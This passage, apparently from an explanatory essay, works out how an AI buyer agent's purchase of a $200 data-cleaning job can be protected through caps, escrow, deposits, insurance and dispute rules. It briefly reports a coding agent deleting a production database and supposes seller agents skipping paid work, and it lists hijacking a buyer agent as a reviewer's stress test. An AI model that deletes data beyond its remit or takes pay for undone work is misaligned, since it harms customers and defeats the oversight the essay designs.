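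Hu and Rong attach no dollar amounts to the tiers. The price alone would put the $200 job in T1, but the customer list pushes it into T2. T2's requirements are hard to meet because few sellers can supply proofs yet, and each extra validator would also see the list. It may be easier to move the job down a tier by leaving out phone numbers and order histories, although TidyRows would then have less information for deciding whether two entries for "J. Smith" are the same customer.

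Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", which gives agents with weak records tighter caps and more oversight, so the limits depend on the agent as well as the task. Hu and Rong are stricter and would never let a good reputation replace the core safeguards.

The stricter rule seems better for access to data, because an operator can replace the model behind a good record and narrow permissions barely hinder an honest seller. Spending caps are a better way to reward a good record. A company might pay a newcomer at most $20 at a time and a proven seller up to $200.

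### Least privilege and spending caps

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when needed and lose it when the task ends. Permissions should cover operations as well as data. TidyRows might be allowed to read three columns and write to a copy of the database, but not to delete anything from the original.

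Caps also need something to enforce them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) gives each tier of agents a budget ceiling but leaves enforcement to future work. Among other options, it suggests that agents deposit computing time and forfeit it if they break a contract. A payment provider that refuses any purchase over the cap is more useful to the company than a deposit, because the money is never spent.

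Paying in stages limits the loss without any new technology. Suppose the company sorts its file by postcode, splits it into ten batches and pays $20 in advance for each. If a seller's batches are either all good or all bad, and the company can tell which after the first, a bad seller costs it $20 instead of $200. The company then needs only a 0.25 probability of good work (20/80) to break even, down from 0.77, so it can hire a newcomer whose probability of good work is estimated at 0.50.

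A dishonest seller could clean nine batches and take the last $20 without cleaning the final batch, but that loss is small. A bigger drawback is that a customer listed under two postcodes may end up in two batches, and TidyRows can't detect duplicates across batches.

Some decisions should still go to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the principal explicitly approve any irreversible or high-value transaction. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them by habit. For this job, an employee should approve sending out the customer list, but the agent can look up individual addresses without approval.

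### A deposit from a newcomer

Suppose the newcomer wants the whole $200 in advance. At an estimate of 0.50, the buyer agent should refuse. The seller then offers a $160 deposit, which goes to the company if the work is bad and somebody detects it. If D is the deposit and d is the share of failures detected, the average loss from a bad job falls from L to

L − dD

If checks catch 90% of failures, the company recovers an average of $144 per bad job, so its loss falls to $56. The break-even probability becomes 56/(60 + 56), or 0.48, and the buyer agent accepts. If checks catch only 20% of failures, the average loss is $168 and the break-even probability is 0.74, so the agent declines.

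In the first case, the company gains an average of only $2 a job, and having an employee check 60 rows by hand would cost $15. The deposit is therefore worth accepting only with a very cheap check, such as a program that counts planted duplicates. The check must also catch at least 87.5% of failures, or the company loses money on average.

The deposit also affects how the seller behaves. Suppose TidyRows would save $100 by skipping the work. It has a reason to do the job only if

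dD > 100

At 90% detection, skipping costs it $144 on average, so the deposit deters it. At 20%, skipping costs $32 on average and leaves it $68 better off. The deposit would have to exceed $500 to deter it at that detection rate.

A deposit can discourage an incompetent seller from applying, though it can't make the seller competent. If the check catches 90% of failed jobs, a seller that fails half its jobs forfeits an average of $72 a job, compared with about $7 for one that fails one job in twenty. If the check also wrongly fails 5% of good files, even a seller that never fails a job loses an average of $8 a job and will probably add that to its price.

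The company benefits from this arrangement only if it receives the forfeited deposit. If the marketplace keeps it, TidyRows has the same reason to do the work, but a bad job still costs the company $200.

### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it once the work meets agreed conditions. For the $200 job, escrow is better than the deposit because a refund returns the full price and the seller doesn't need any cash of its own. The table compares the two, assuming as before that skipping the work saves the seller $100.

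| Arrangement | Failures detected | Company's average loss on a bad job | Break-even probability | Average cost to the seller of skipping the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance, no deposit | Any share | $200 | 0.77 | $0 |
| Payment in advance, $160 deposit | 90% | $56 | 0.48 | $144 |
| Payment in advance, $160 deposit | 20% | $168 | 0.74 | $32 |
| $200 in escrow | 90% | $20 | 0.25 | $180 |
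| $200 in escrow | 20% | $160 | 0.73 | $40 |

With escrow and 90% detection, the company can spend $15 on a hand check and still gain $5 on average from a newcomer. Escrow fails at 20% detection for the same reason as the deposit.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats jobs differently when the agent must handle the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, because escrow covers only the agent's fee. In its example, a user wants $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee goes into escrow. An underwriter charges the user 20 cents to take on the risk to the $10 and requires the agent to lock up $1 as collateral. A user who declines this cover must sign a statement accepting the risk.

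In ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues, a single evaluator decides whether the seller gets paid, and its decision is final. The standard allows the buyer to be the evaluator, so a dishonest buyer could take a good file, reject it and get a refund. It could also let the deadline pass, after which anyone can trigger the refund. An independent evaluator could prevent this by holding the file until it has approved the payment.

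### Deposits that pay out automatically

Two research groups built systems in 2026 that pay customers from an operator's deposit. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), an operator registers specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list, and deposits money to back each one. Software records every tool the agent uses and regularly sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record, so the operator can't rewrite it later. A customer who suspects a violation posts a small bond and files a claim. The customer wins if the operator doesn't produce a matching record within three days.

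In tests on three sets of tasks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that had any, and wrongly reported violations in 6.7% of the others. It caught 92–94% of successful attempts to hijack the agents, but only 16–19% of runs with violations in customer-service tasks, where permission was often embedded in ordinary conversation. Recording permissions in a structured form raised the customer-service rate to about 60%.

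If the same rates applied to TidyRows's $160 deposit, 92% would be enough both to deter skipping and to satisfy the buyer, and 19% would be enough for neither. About 60% would almost be enough to deter skipping but would fall well short of the 87.5% the buyer needs. The system also handles only promises that a program can check against the record, such as "pay only approved merchants", but not "merge only entries that are really the same customer".

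Recourse, a system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring deleted rows from a backup, and then pays for what remains. In a simulated database, it cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and repair alone. An ordinary escrow service run by one company did equally well. The advantage of Recourse's blockchain is that no single company can refuse to pay or block a complaint, which matters only if the customer has reason to distrust the company holding the money.

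Their tests also show why one deposit shouldn't back many jobs. A deposit ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Agents are especially likely to fail together, because one bad update affects every customer. If TidyRows backed 50 open jobs with a single $160 deposit and an update ruined them all, each customer would get $3.20. Recourse avoids this by accepting a new job only if the deposit covers the combined maximum payouts for that job and all open jobs.

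### Disputes

Tomašev and colleagues would treat a job as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a bond as large as the seller's. Most jobs would then need no adjudication. If software can't settle a dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who gets the money. If the buyer discovers an error after the period ends, the seller's reputation would still fall, but the buyer would not get a refund.

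Recourse works the other way round. The customer states the loss, and the payout goes ahead unless somebody disputes it. This depends on somebody finding it worthwhile to look. Suppose that inspecting a claim costs c, and that the challenger wins b if the claim proves false and loses b if it proves true. Challenging pays only if the probability that the claim is false exceeds

(1 + c/b) / 2

With $20 bonds and a $15 inspection, a challenger expects to profit only if the claim is more than 87.5% likely to be false, so nobody would challenge a claim that was merely suspicious. With $200 bonds, the threshold falls to about 54%. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulation, losses rose about fivefold when customers inflated their claims and nobody challenged them.

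Settling a claim can also cost more than the claim is worth. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that an undisputed claim on Ethereum's main network costs about $167 in fees at typical prices, which is more than the $160 deposit. Cheaper networks exist, and a marketplace's own complaints desk may be enough for small jobs.

Contracts can prevent some disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends agreeing in advance on an arbitrator, a standard of evidence and a cancellation period for high-value commitments, but warns that these work "only at human speed". A one-day cancellation period is useful when the work is a cleaned file, but it cannot undo a data leak that happened in the first minute.

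### Insurance

Insurance can't make a bad risk profitable. For the newcomer with a $160 deposit and 90% detection, an insurer would pay an average of $28 a job to cover the remaining loss. If the company paid exactly that as a premium, its average gain would still be $2, but the premium would also have to cover the insurer's costs and profit, which would use up the $2. Insurance is more useful against rare losses too large for the company or the seller to absorb, such as a leak of the whole customer list.

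Insurance for such losses is new. In August 2026, insurers were still unsure whether an AI agent counts as an attacker under existing policies and who is liable for what it does, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Some have responded by excluding AI from their cover. In October, Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that the start-up Harbor had raised $10 million to insure the losses this leaves uncovered. Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block their bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

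In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. It covers both a business's own losses and claims by others (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). An agent can trigger the policy by exceeding its authority, exposing data, producing inaccurate results or being manipulated. Cowbell sells it on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

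A policy like this could help with the data-cleaning job if TidyRows bought it and the company asked for proof. It probably wouldn't cover the $200, since business policies usually leave small losses to the customer. Liability insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate fraud by the policyholder, so the policy may not help if TidyRows itself sold the list.

### What operators owe

For losses above the deposit and the insurance limit, the company depends on the operator's legal liability. The company can sue TidyRows Ltd even if, as Xu argues, nobody can take an agent to court. But it has to know the operator's name, and it can recover the loss only if TidyRows has the money to pay.

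Tomašev and colleagues would then have TidyRows seek the money from whichever subcontractor was at fault. TidyRows may not recover much if that subcontractor is a model provider. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Suppose a model's error causes TidyRows to leak the list, the company's losses come to $20,000, and TidyRows has paid $1,000 for the model over the past year. Unless an exception applies, TidyRows can recover at most $1,000 and must cover the other $19,000 itself.

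Some customers depend on the seller's goodwill to be compensated when an agent causes harm. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund. A contract that states the remedy in advance is better for the customer, especially when the seller has no public image to protect.

### Objections to deposits

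Deposits favour sellers with money. A small developer with 20 open jobs, each requiring a $160 deposit, would have to lock up $3,200, which a large company would hardly notice. Hu and Rong warn that high deposits could concentrate the market among a few sellers, and suggest keeping deposits small for low-risk tasks and raising them with the possible harm. Escrow avoids most of the problem for jobs where only the price is at risk. For other jobs, Bindschaedler and colleagues would allow a third party to post the deposit, presumably for a fee.

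Xu proposes instead that agents without assets put up their reputations as collateral. This requires no cash, but damaging an agent's reputation doesn't repay the buyer, and a new agent has no reputation to put up.

Poorer buyers could also lose out, because if proofs and deposits add to the price, safety may become what Tomašev and colleagues call a "luxury good". They want mandatory checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions and health data, so that sellers can't compete by skipping them. The rule would protect buyers who don't know what to ask for, but also make the cheapest services more expensive.

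Deposits also don't stop an attacker who is willing to lose them. If a rival would pay $5,000 for the customer list, a thief would gladly give up a $160 deposit. With a 20% chance of detection, deterring the thief would take a deposit of more than $25,000, and no honest data cleaner would put down that much for a $200 job. Someone who just wants to hurt the company may not be deterred by any amount. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that an operator could also drain its own deposit by making its agent break a promise to an account the operator secretly controls, then collecting the payout before real customers claim.

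Deposits also pay out only after the harm is done. This is acceptable when money can repair the harm, as with the $200, but no payment can make a leaked list private again. These objections are good reasons to limit access before relying on deposits, but they aren't reasons to avoid deposits or escrow for losses that a buyer can measure and a seller can repay.

### A procedure for the buyer agent

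A buyer agent, or the ordinary code around it, can put these protections together in seven steps:

1. List everything the seller could cost the company, including data and access as well as money.
2. Remove any access the job doesn't need, and cap the rest.
3. If something irreplaceable is still at risk, require the operator's legal name and a person's approval.
4. Estimate the probability of good work from records of similar jobs by the same configuration.
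5. Choose a check, and measure how many failures it catches by trying it on files with known faults.
6. Put the price in escrow, and add a deposit or insurance if the seller could do more damage than that.
7. Recalculate the break-even probability, including the cost of the check. If the seller falls short, make the job smaller, try another seller or ask a person.

The table shows how this might work out for three purchases.

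| | 5.5-cent address lookup | $200 job with a harmless list | $200 job with a sensitive customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 5.5 cents and one wrong address | $200 | Far more than $200, and impossible to undo |
| Identity | Control of a key | A lasting identity | The operator's verified legal name |
| Access | One address | A copy of the file | Only the necessary columns, inside an attested program |
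| Payment | In advance, with a daily cap | Escrow | Escrow, plus proof of liability insurance |
| Check | An occasional sample | Planted duplicates | Planted duplicates and a review of the program |
| Person's approval | For the daily cap | For the budget | Before any data leaves the company |

The last column could easily cost more than the $60 the company hopes to gain. If so, it should clean the list itself.

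### Tests for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a marketplace or protocol for agents can apply the following tests. A good design passes all of them or states which ones it leaves to others.

1. **Hijack the buyer agent.** It can't spend more than its cap or reach data that the job doesn't need, even if it signs several purchases at once.
2. **Deliver bad work.** The checks catch enough of it that cheating costs the seller more than it saves.
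3. **Refuse to pay for good work.** The seller still gets its money, and the buyer can't decide the dispute alone.
4. **Return under a new name, with a thousand fake customers.** The seller gains less from this than it costs.
5. **Replace the seller's model overnight.** Buyers find out, or the limits are tight enough that they don't need to.
6. **Make every open job fail on the same day.** The deposits and insurance still pay each customer the promised amount.
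7. **Trace a leak.** The victim can find a legally responsible operator and prove what happened without relying on the operator's own logs.
8. **Bring in an honest newcomer with little money.** It can win a small first job and earn its way to larger ones.
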